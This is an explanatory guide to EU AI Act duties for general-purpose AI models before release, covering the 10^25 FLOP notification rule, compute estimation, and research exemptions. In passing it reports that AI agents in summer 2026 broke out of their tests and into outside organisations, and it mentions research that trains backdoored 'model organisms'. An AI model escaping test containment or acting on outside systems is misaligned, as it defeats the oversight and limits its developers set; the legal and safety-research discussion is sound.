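# EU AI Act duties for general-purpose AI models before they are placed on the market

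## How the AI Act ties its duties to placing a model on the market

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The large language models behind chatbots are the usual example. Companies that supply such models in the EU must document them, and the makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risks those models pose to society at large.

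Most of these duties begin when a company first supplies the model on the EU market. By then the company has usually been training, testing and using the model for months. Some of the Act's rules also apply during those months, but they are scattered through the Act and leave room for disagreement about how far they go.

### Product-safety law and a product that acts before its sale

The AI Act is the same kind of law as the EU's rules on machinery and medical devices. According to its first recital (one of the numbered explanations that open an EU law), its purpose is to improve the functioning of the internal market through uniform rules for the development, supply and use of AI systems (Council of the European Union, 2024). Much of its vocabulary also comes from product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product or is meant for a use that the Act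 lists as high-risk, such as hiring or credit scoring. The maker of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, put a CE mark on the system and answer to a market surveillance authority, much as a lift maker must.

It makes sense to apply the law when a product is supplied, because a faulty toaster endangers far more people once it is on sale than while engineers are testing it. Manufacturers therefore check their products beforehand, and the law holds them responsible for the result once they start selling. The rules for high-risk AI systems follow this pattern closely. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act, providers must ensure that a high-risk system complies before they supply it.

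Tying duties to placing a model on the market suits general-purpose models poorly. A developer may spend months training a model and more months testing it, and its own staff may meanwhile use it to write the company's code. The model can do damage during that time, before any sale. Somebody could steal it, or it could act on the outside world during a test, as AI agents did in summer 2026 when they broke into outside organisations.

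Article 55 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires makers of the riskiest models to address risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its release or use. But the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3, in the European Commission's online text, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. It is not obvious how these two provisions fit together.

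A duty can also affect a company before it falls due. Every model provider must write technical documentation that describes the training process and the energy it consumed. Even if that document is only due at release, a company that kept no records during training would struggle to write it. Other duties fall due before release. A company that learns that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in training) has at most two weeks to tell the Commission, whatever the model's release date.

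### Models, systems, and who answers for them

A *model* is the component that training produces. It becomes part of an AI *system* once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A chatbot app, for example, is a system built around a language model. The Act has separate rules for models and systems, so one company can have one set of duties for the model and another for the app.

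Whether a model counts as general-purpose is partly a judgement call. In its questions and answers on the subject, the European Commission offers a rough test, which a model meets if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A large model that only transcribes speech may still be too narrow to qualify, and a smaller model may be general enough. General-purpose models are classed as having systemic risk if their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can designate others.

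The *provider* is the company or body that develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and then supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. If a software firm sells a tool for sorting job applications and a supermarket chain uses it to choose cashiers, the firm is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan a personal holiday is neither. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model does not normally become the provider of a new one. In the Commission's view, it does so only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

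*Placing on the market* is the first supply of a model or system for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. If a developer opens paid online access to its new model for European customers on a Monday, it places the model on the market that day, and later sign-ups do not change the date. Free supply also counts if it is part of a commercial activity, so a company cannot avoid the duties by offering its model as a free download.

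The developer's location makes no difference. If a developer supplies a model only outside the EU and another firm builds it into a product for Europeans, the model enters the EU market at that point, according to the Commission's guidelines as summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The original developer is then the model's provider, unless it had explicitly excluded use in the EU, in which case the other firm is the provider.

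*Putting into service* means supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or starting to use it oneself in the EU, for its intended purpose. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system and starts using it for loans has put that system into service, even though it hasn't sold it.

The Act uses the term "putting into service" for systems only. A company becomes the provider of a system by supplying it or starting to use it, but becomes the provider of a model only by placing it on the market. Under Recital 97, however, a developer that builds its model into its own system and then supplies that system or puts it into service also counts as having placed the model on the market, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. There is an exception for some purely internal uses, but not for models with systemic risk.

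### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53, in the European Commission's online text, sets duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the authorities on request. It must also give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to provide the documentation for authorities and other companies, unless the model carries systemic risk. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must generally also appoint a representative in the Union before it places the model on the market.

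Article 55 adds further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against cyberattack.

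### Who enforces the rules

The Commission alone enforces the chapter on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it can request documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers send notifications and incident reports to the AI Office through a secure platform, EU SEND.

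National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. The AI Office supervises the rest, and the EU expanded its role in July 2026 by amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Office alone now supervises systems built on a general-purpose model that the same company, or another in its group, developed. It also supervises systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some systems built on a company's own model, including AI in regulated products and certain systems of banks, police and border agencies.

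When a developer sells a chat assistant that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If a small firm licenses the same model to build a hiring tool, the AI Office still supervises the model, but a national authority supervises the tool and the employers who use it. The national authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over the model when the authority's own work requires it. The small firm can complain to the AI Office, and a panel of independent scientific experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model.

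### How much weight each text carries

The Act's articles are binding law. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent information page, gives the usual rule that recitals are not binding on their own, but that courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), issued in July 2025, set out how the Commission understands the Act's main terms. They do not bind anyone outside the Commission, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. Still, the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that departs from them should expect the Commission to object.

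The Code of Practice, also from July 2025, is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A provider that signs can use it to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55, but signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only a harmonised European standard, a technical standard that the Commission requests from the European standards bodies, can create one. The Omnibus recitals describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect", and the amendments removed the Commission's power to approve this one through a binding act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the Code is adequate. A provider that does not sign must show compliance by other means and will probably face closer scrutiny, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

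This ranking matters in the months before release because the relevant rules sit at different levels. The two-week notification is in an article, the rule on internal use is in a recital, and the broadest claim, that a provider's duties run from the start of pre-training (the first and largest phase of training), comes from the Commission's guidelines. A company that skips the notification breaks the law. If it treats its documentation duties as starting only at release, it is relying on the Court to reject the Commission's interpretation.

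### When the rules apply

The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. These dates are set by Article 113, which *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reprints in its amended form. Article 113 applied the chapter on models early but delayed the article on fines. The Commission's investigative powers are in a different chapter, which took effect with most of the Act. During that first year, the AI Office offered to work informally with providers and promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment in the Code as acting in good faith.

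Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. Models placed on the market from 2 August 2025 onwards must comply from the start. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page gives the same dates. The Omnibus did not change them, but it postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

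The table matches the rules to the stages of a model's life. In real projects these stages can overlap. For example, a company may test a model during training and use it internally while testing continues.

| Stage | Rule that may apply | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP | Article 52 |
| Training | The same notification, if the company learns only now that the model has passed or will pass the threshold | Article 52 |
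| | Documentation and risk duties from the start of pre-training | Commission guidelines, on Articles 53 and 55 |
| Testing | Exemption for certain research, testing and development | Articles 2(6) and 2(8) |
| | Conditions for testing high-risk systems in the real world | Article 60 |
| Internal use | Some internal uses count as placing the model on the market | Recital 97 |
| | Duties for a system that the company puts into service for itself | Articles on AI systems |
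| Release | Appoint an EU representative beforehand, if the provider is outside the EU | Article 54 |
| | Full model duties | Article 53, plus Article 55 for systemic risk |
| | Model Report to the AI Office on the model's risks and safeguards | Code of Practice, for signatories to its safety chapter |

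## A training run that will pass the compute threshold

Suppose a company plans to train a language model with 300 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 12 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words), and to sell access to it in the EU later in the year. The training run will take about 2.16 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly twice the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so the company has to notify the Commission. In the Commission's view, the deadline for notifying it can pass before training starts.

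In the notice, the company tells the AI Office that a model of this class is coming and how much compute it will take. The company must give notice even if nothing has gone wrong, and the notice doesn't count as an incident report if something goes wrong later.

### The presumption and the two-week deadline

In Article 51, "high-impact capabilities" means capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless the provider shows otherwise. A company can work out this compute before training, when there is no model to test yet.

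Article 52 then requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met". The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which shows the Act as of 27 July 2026, marks no Digital Omnibus changes to this article.

The two weeks more plausibly run from whichever starting point comes first than from whichever one the company prefers. If a company could always wait until the run crossed the threshold, it would never have to act on what it knew beforehand, and the second half of the sentence would have no effect.

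The recitals support early notification. According to *Recital 112*, as reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute up front, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. Early notice helps the AI Office anticipate the release and lets the provider start talking to the office. The recital treats this as especially important for open-source models, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release. In the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office also tells providers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

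In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission goes a little further than the article. It wants a notice once the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the requirement, which is a lower standard than knowing that it will. For example, a company might plan a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and intend to extend it by a fifth, to 1.08 × 10^25, if the early results look good. The company doesn't know that it will pass the threshold, but the Commission expects a notice if the extension is reasonably likely. A court might hold the Commission to the narrower wording of the article. Until one does, waiting is risky and saves the company only a fairly short letter.

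How this early duty fits with the research exemption is a separate problem. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house falls outside the Act. For signatories of the Code's safety chapter, a deadline for the Framework, which describes how they assess and reduce systemic risks, also runs from the notice.

The notice can be brief. Under Article 52, it must include the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement. The Commission takes this to mean the estimated compute to two significant figures, here 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of how the company estimated it, including any approximations. The company doesn't have to attach a risk assessment or test results unless it wants to contest the classification.

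A firm also becomes a provider, with the same duty to notify, if it modifies someone else's systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original compute. If it cannot find out or estimate the original compute, it should use a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, as the cutoff. A firm may therefore have to notify even when its modification alone uses far less compute than the threshold.

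### What counts as training compute

The European Commission expects a provider to estimate the training compute before starting the large pre-training run. It treats the start of that run as the beginning of the model's lifecycle, even if smaller experimental runs came earlier. Any further work the provider does on the model, before or after release, counts as work on the same model, so the provider cannot restart the compute count by fine-tuning the model and renaming it.

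The estimate therefore has to cover more than pre-training. If a company plans 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives scores, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The plan exceeds the threshold from the start, even though pre-training alone does not reach it.

As a general rule, the provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines apply the rule as follows.

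| Compute spent on | Counts? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other training that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded data | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights that the provider merges into the model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
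| Evaluations and adversarial testing | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Training a parent model whose abilities the provider passes on to this one (distillation) | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers | No |
| Repeating calculations during training to save memory | No |

The rule on discarded data can add a lot to the compute total. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, since it needed them all to find the best ten.

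The rules are more lenient about distillation. Suppose a company trains a very large model, keeps it in-house and uses it to generate private training text for a smaller model that the company sells. The compute used to generate the text counts towards the smaller model's total, but the compute used to train the large model does not, even though the smaller model may owe much of its ability to that training.

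### Two ways to estimate it

The first method starts from the model's architecture. The provider multiplies the number of operations in one full pass through the model, forward and back, by the number of passes during training. For some large language models of the standard transformer design, the guidelines give a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 reflects roughly two operations per parameter for each token on the forward pass and four on the backward pass. For the company in the example:

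6 × (300 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) = 2.16 × 10^25 FLOP

The shortcut works only for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few parts of the model. If the 300-billion-parameter model used only 30 billion parameters per token, the full calculation would give about a tenth of the compute, or 2.16 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company would not have to give notice.

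The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the share of that speed that the chips reach on average. In one of its examples, the European Commission assumes Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second and 50% utilisation. On those assumptions, about 16,200 chips deliver 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second. After 2.7 million seconds, or about 31 days, they will have performed the same 2.16 × 10^25 operations.

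Providers may use either method, or another one, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Chips can perform low-precision operations faster, so a company that switches to them may finish training sooner, but the switch does not lower its count.

With an error of 30% either way, the company's estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 means the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.9 × 10^25, all of which is above the threshold. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 would be harder to interpret, because the true figure could be 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold. In that case the Commission doesn't require immediate notice, but it expects the company to closely monitor its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life.

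### The run on a calendar

Suppose the company settles its plan and reserves the chips on 1 March, then starts training on 1 April. At 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second, the cluster performs about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP a day. The training run passes the threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 14 days and finishes after about 31.

| Date | What happens | Notice due if the two weeks start here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The company settles the plan and estimates 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 15 March |
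| 31 March | Last day to make the estimate before the run | 14 April |
| 1 April | Pre-training starts | |
| 15 April | The run passes 10^25 FLOP | 29 April |
| 2 May | The run ends | |

If the deadline is counted from the plan, the notice is due more than two weeks before training starts. If it is counted from the date the run crosses the threshold, the notice is due 45 days after that first deadline, when only three days of the run are left. If the Commission is right about when companies should estimate their compute, even a company that waited until 31 March to do so would have to notify by 14 April, a day before the crossing.

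On a faster cluster, a deadline counted from when the run crosses the threshold would be even less useful to the AI Office. At twice the speed, the run would cross the threshold after about seven days and end after less than 16. The deadline would fall more than five days after training ended, which is hard to reconcile with a recital about the AI Office learning of models before their training ends.

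The guidelines don't explain what the company must do about systemic risks between 1 and 15 April. A model belongs to the systemic-risk class from the moment it meets the condition in Article 51, which on this calendar is 15 April. But the Commission also wants the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, which here begins on 1 April. The company would be in a weak position if it did nothing about the risks until mid-April, because it had already told the AI Office in March that the model would be in that class.

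### Arguing that the model is an exception

A provider can submit arguments with its notice to show that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The main argument the European Commission accepts is that the model does not or will not match the most advanced models. The provider has to supply the evidence, which should include benchmark results, or forecast results if the model isn't finished. The Commission also strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the training data, the expected use of tools and the length of text the model can handle.

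Planned safeguards, such as filtering dangerous answers or restricting who can use the model, do not help a company at this stage. In the Commission's view, a model that needs such measures still poses the risks. The measures can count later towards the company's duty to reduce risks under Article 55.

The argument is harder to make because the company in the example would have to notify in March, when it has only forecasts of what the model will be able to do. To succeed, its arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question, and the Commission will also consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision, and the provider has a right to reply and to see the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission decides.

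If the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider is free of the extra duties from the day it learns of the decision. The provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information proves substantially incomplete or wrong. The Commission can still designate the model later on other grounds.

More providers may take this route over time. The Commission expects the level that counts as "the most advanced models" to rise as models improve, while the compute threshold stays the same until someone changes it. A training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP may now produce a fairly ordinary model, even if a run of that size produced one of the best in the world a few years ago, and the provider would have a decent case. The Act describes such cases as exceptional, but there could be many of them.

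### Designation without a notice

A provider cannot keep a model out of the class by failing to notify the Commission. If the Commission learns of an unreported model above the threshold, it can designate the model itself and fine the provider. The provider's duties then date back to the moment the model met the condition. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* page adds that the scientific panel should alert the Commission to models that may belong in the class.

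The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Its 2025 questions and answers list examples of these criteria, including the results of capability evaluations, the number of users, how far the model can scale and its access to tools. For these models, the duties start only when the provider learns of the decision.

A provider whose model has been designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment no earlier than six months after the decision. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission turns it down, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. For example, if the Commission designates a model on 1 June and turns down a request on 15 January, the provider can make its next request on 15 July.

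Article 52 gives this right only to providers whose models the Commission has designated on the Annex XIII criteria, and gives no equivalent to a company whose model passed the compute threshold and whose arguments the Commission rejected. This is another reason for a company to include all its arguments and evidence in the first notice, even though it has the least evidence at that point.

### Who has notified, and the missing list

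If a provider was training or planning a model with systemic risk on 2 August 2025 for later release in the EU, the European Commission expected the provider to notify it within two weeks of that date. The Commission could not yet fine providers that failed to notify it, but it could already designate models and decide on providers' arguments.

The names of the companies that notified, and of the models concerned, are not public. The European Commission confirms only that the AI Office has received information from providers of the most advanced models since 2025 and has held technical talks with them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and put additional questions about Article 55 to providers of models with systemic risk. The Office had to decide which providers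 those were, so it must have some internal list by now.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. No official list is publicly known as of early December 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that when the Commission was asked in September about the agents that had broken out of their tests, it would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU.

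The confidentiality clause may partly explain this. A company that started a very large run in April would want to hide that from competitors. That reason is much weaker once the model is on sale, and Article 52 sets no deadline for publishing the list. For now, a business that builds on someone else's model has no official list to check whether the model is in the class, and outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has notified in confidence or failed to notify.

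### Whether 10^25 is still a good trigger

Complaints about the threshold began before the duty applied. France asked the Commission to update it by August 2025, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). In July 2025, independent experts who had helped draft the Code's risk chapters called for a higher threshold, according to the news service MLex (2025). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note of February 2026 made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory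 threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

The threshold is still 10^25. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September paper on regulating the computing that models use after training, lists it as in force. In May 2026 the European Commission's page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the July 2025 version, and no later revision is publicly known. The Commission could change the threshold by a delegated act, which amends details of a law without reopening the whole law. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

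The same paper cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. A US executive order, since revoked, also used 10^26. A higher threshold is attractive because it would exclude many ordinary models.

Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 make the idea look risky. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before any later training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes the article, Anthropic's frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including later stages of training, and in many cases considerably less. One reply points out that this statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, including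 some that advanced the frontier, so the largest may have used more.

These models may all have comfortably passed 10^25, and the statement doesn't show that any fell below it. But it does show that a threshold of 10^26 would leave most of the year's Claude models outside the presumption, including some of the most capable models anyone had released. They could still belong to the class because of their capabilities, but the European Commission holds that only the compute thresholds currently trigger the duty to notify. The AI Office would therefore have to find and designate them itself, probably after training had ended.

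Even the present threshold misses some models that may matter. The law firm Cravath (2026) argues that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs let developers reach similar abilities with far fewer operations, so smaller runs can pose similar risks. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model for designing proteins, as a model with systemic risk even though its developer trained it with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, and its own rough test covers models that generate language, images or video.

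*Beyond Training* describes four methods that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a highly capable model below the threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model it already has, or let the model use more compute when it answers. The Commission's counting rules cover much of the first three, since a developer that starts from existing weights must count the compute used to train them. The rules don't cover the fourth, because the threshold is based on training compute, which is the same whether a model takes an hour to answer or answers at once.

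Kaplan credits OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, with proposing pretraining loss as an alternative measure for limits that the labs would set themselves, and sees both advantages and drawbacks in it. Loss would reflect better algorithms, which a count of operations ignores. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, which the EU's count includes, and a company can only forecast the loss before a run starts. Compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model will be, but it is still the most practical number available for a notice due in March about a model that will exist in May.

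The compute figure is also self-reported, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, but the two methods of estimating it offer some check. If the AI Office doubted the figure of 2.2 × 10^25, it could ask for the size of the model and its training data, then for the cluster's usage records, and see whether the two estimates roughly agreed.

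## Research and testing in the laboratory before release

The company sent its notice in March, trained its model in April and plans to sell access to it in the EU from 1 September. Over the summer, its engineers fine-tune the model, attack it to find weaknesses and discard the versions that do badly. Two paragraphs of the AI Act exempt research, and the definition of a general-purpose model contains a further exclusion. Read literally, these provisions exempt all of this summer work, but other articles seem to imply that some duties already apply.

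### Research for science and research for a product

The Act exempts certain models and systems under Article 2(6) and certain work under Article 2(8). Article 2(6), as reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, covers models and systems developed and put into service specifically and solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. This exemption has no end date. If a university group trains a language model to study how such models store facts, the model stays outside the Act for as long as the group uses it for nothing else.

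Article 2(8) exempts from the AI Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before it goes on the market or into service, even if the work is entirely commercial. The developer must still follow other EU law, such as the rules on personal data. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which has its own rules.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25* gives the reasons for both. The Act should respect the freedom of science, so it leaves out models built only for science. For "product-oriented" research, the recital adds, the Act should also not apply until the product goes on the market or into service. All research should still meet recognised ethical and professional standards, according to the end of the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

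The scientific research exemption in Article 2(6) does not cover the company's model, because the company is building it to sell. The legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) emphasizes the words "specifically" and "sole" in the exemption. A model with both a scientific and a commercial purpose does not qualify. Recital 25 also keeps in scope any other AI system that people may use for research, so a commercial chatbot does not become exempt when a biologist uses it to plan experiments.

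Recital 109 is looser and would exempt people who develop *or* use a model for scientific research, so the duties might not apply to the biologist's chatbot after all. Pistillo rejects that argument because, under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a recital cannot override an article.

The company must therefore rely on the exemption in Article 2(8), whose limits are also unclear. Pistillo divides development into planning and experiments, pre-training, and later training to improve the model, and finds that the exemption could cover all of these stages or only some. He also argues that the exemption can end before any sale if the company starts using the model for its own purposes.

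### Borrowing a distinction from chemicals law

The Act doesn't define scientific research or product-oriented research. Pistillo looks for guidance in REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, which also separates the two and exempts scientific research from some of its requirements.

Under REACH, scientific research means experiments, analysis or research under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product and process orientated research means scientific development related to a product, or the further development of a substance. Guidance from the European Chemicals Agency lists diagnostic tests in a laboratory as an example of scientific research, and scaling up a production process in a pilot plant as an example of product and process orientated research. Conditions are controlled if the laboratory limits people's exposure to the substance, for instance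 by letting only qualified staff handle it and by collecting the waste.

Pistillo takes two tests from this, the scale of the work and its purpose, and tries them on AI research.

| Work | Which side it falls on |
|---|---|
| Training a "model organism", a model with a deliberate fault such as a hidden backdoor, to see whether safety training removes it | Scientific |
| Training a model with an architecture like GPT-2's and forcing most of its weights to zero, so that researchers can trace its computations (OpenAI) | Scientific |
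| Simulating how a fruit fly walks and flies, to learn how brain and body produce behaviour (Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute) | Scientific |
| Building a reinforcement learning pipeline that fixes vulnerabilities in current systems | Product-oriented |
| Getting more work out of the graphics chips used for training | Product-oriented |

Pistillo doubts how well the comparison holds. The Large Hadron Collider is plainly science, yet about 3,000 people signed one of its teams' paper announcing the Higgs boson. If AI helps with projects of that size, a rule that science must be small will exclude some of the best research. The purpose test can include too much, since a new training method may start as pure theory and end up in a product the next year. REACH doesn't rank the two tests. Article 2(6) may also be meant for scientific projects generally, rather than for research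 on AI.

Controlled conditions probably transfer to AI better than the tonnage limit does. A small model with open internet access can do more harm during an experiment than a large one on an isolated machine. Pistillo suggests that the law can be lenient with scientific research partly because an accident in a well-controlled experiment stays small. That reason also applies to software.

Suppose the company's safety team trains ten small models with hidden faults to test whether its audit method finds them. If the team studies the models and then deletes them, Article 2(6) may well exempt them. If it developed the method to decide whether the commercial model was ready for sale, the purpose starts to look product-oriented. The distinction hardly matters before release, because Article 2(8) exempts the work either way, but it would matter if the company kept the ten models and put them to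 use.

Michèle Finck, a law professor at Tübingen, published an article on these exemptions in 2025, *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption*. In a summary of it, the University of Tübingen's *New Publication on the AI Act's Research Exemption*, she says that the exemptions are ambiguous and hard to apply, that researchers cannot tell when their work falls within the Act, and that the safe space legislators intended may not exist. She asks for clearer guidance. Pistillo cites her article for a comparison with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A GDPR recital calls for a broad view of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded work. On that view, much of a company's laboratory work would count as science. That view is hard to apply to the AI Act because the Act's recital 25 sets product-oriented research apart.

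*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), a position paper for AI researchers, argues that the Act covers many more everyday research practices than they realise. Hospitals face a similar problem. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article for health managers, lists ways a developer could exploit the unclear limits of what counts as laboratory research, such as splitting a model across several systems or feeding live data into a simulation.

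The European Commission has also given academic researchers some relief by changing its proposed compute figure for general-purpose models, which is now 10^23 FLOP. It explains in a footnote to its guidelines that it made the change after finding that several of its smaller examples came from universities and research non-profits. It didn't think the Act should cover such models. The change helps a university with a modest budget, but not one that trains a large model.

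Both exemptions entered the text during the negotiations, in nearly their final form. The earlier draft in Algolia's *Article 2* numbers them 5a and 5b, as drafters do when they insert paragraphs into an existing text. That draft covers "AI systems and models", while the final Act covers "AI systems or AI models". Pistillo asks whether the "or" could exempt a system built only for science even if it contains a general-purpose model. The word is probably weak support for that reading, since the change from "and" looks more like tidying than a deliberate decision.

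### The exclusion inside the definition

Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, ends with an exception for models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. On a literal reading, the company's model is not a general-purpose AI model in June, regardless of its capabilities, but becomes one on 1 September.

Article 3(63) removes the model from the legal category of general-purpose AI models, so the duties in Articles 53 and 55, which apply only to models in that category, do not apply to it. Article 2(8) has a slightly different effect, exempting the work on the model while leaving the model in the category.

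Recital 97 describes the exclusion more narrowly than the article does, covering only models that a developer uses before release for the *sole* purpose of research, development and prototyping. If the developer's staff also use the model to write marketing emails before release, it fits the article's wording better than the recital's.

The European Commission quotes the definition in its 2025 questions and answers but leaves out the exception. The guidelines quote the full definition and discuss capabilities and compute, but they don't explain what the exception does.

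### Where the provisions collide

Article 52 requires notice of a model that is still in training or hasn't started training. But under Article 3(63), such a model doesn't yet seem to count as a general-purpose model. The company may not count as a provider yet either, since it hasn't placed the model on the market.

Article 55(1)(b) causes more trouble, because it covers risks from a model's "development", and Article 2(8) puts development before release outside the Act.

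Lawyers noticed the problem before the duties applied. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), a news summary from April, lists the Act's relevance during development among companies' doubts. By then the Commission had addressed the issue in its questions and answers. It accepted Article 2(8) as the general rule, but held that certain duties "explicitly or implicitly pertain to the development phase" of models intended for the market. Its examples were notifying the Commission, documenting training and testing, and addressing systemic risk. It also promised to clarify the matter.

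The guidelines that followed in July 2025 explain at length when a model's life begins, but their main text never mentions Article 2(8), so they don't explain how a duty during training can coexist with an exemption for training. At least three readings are possible. The question became a practical one in summer 2026, when AI agents broke out of their tests, and the company's position over that summer depends on which reading is right.

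### Only the notice applies before release

On the simplest reading, Article 2(8) exempts all research, testing and development from the whole Regulation until release. Article 3(63) and the definition of a provider support this reading, as does recital 97, under which the duties apply "once" a model is on the market. Under recital 25, the exemption is not limited to scientists. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, treats it as settled that the Act regulates only models on the EU market and that Articles 2(8) and 3(63) exclude research before that.

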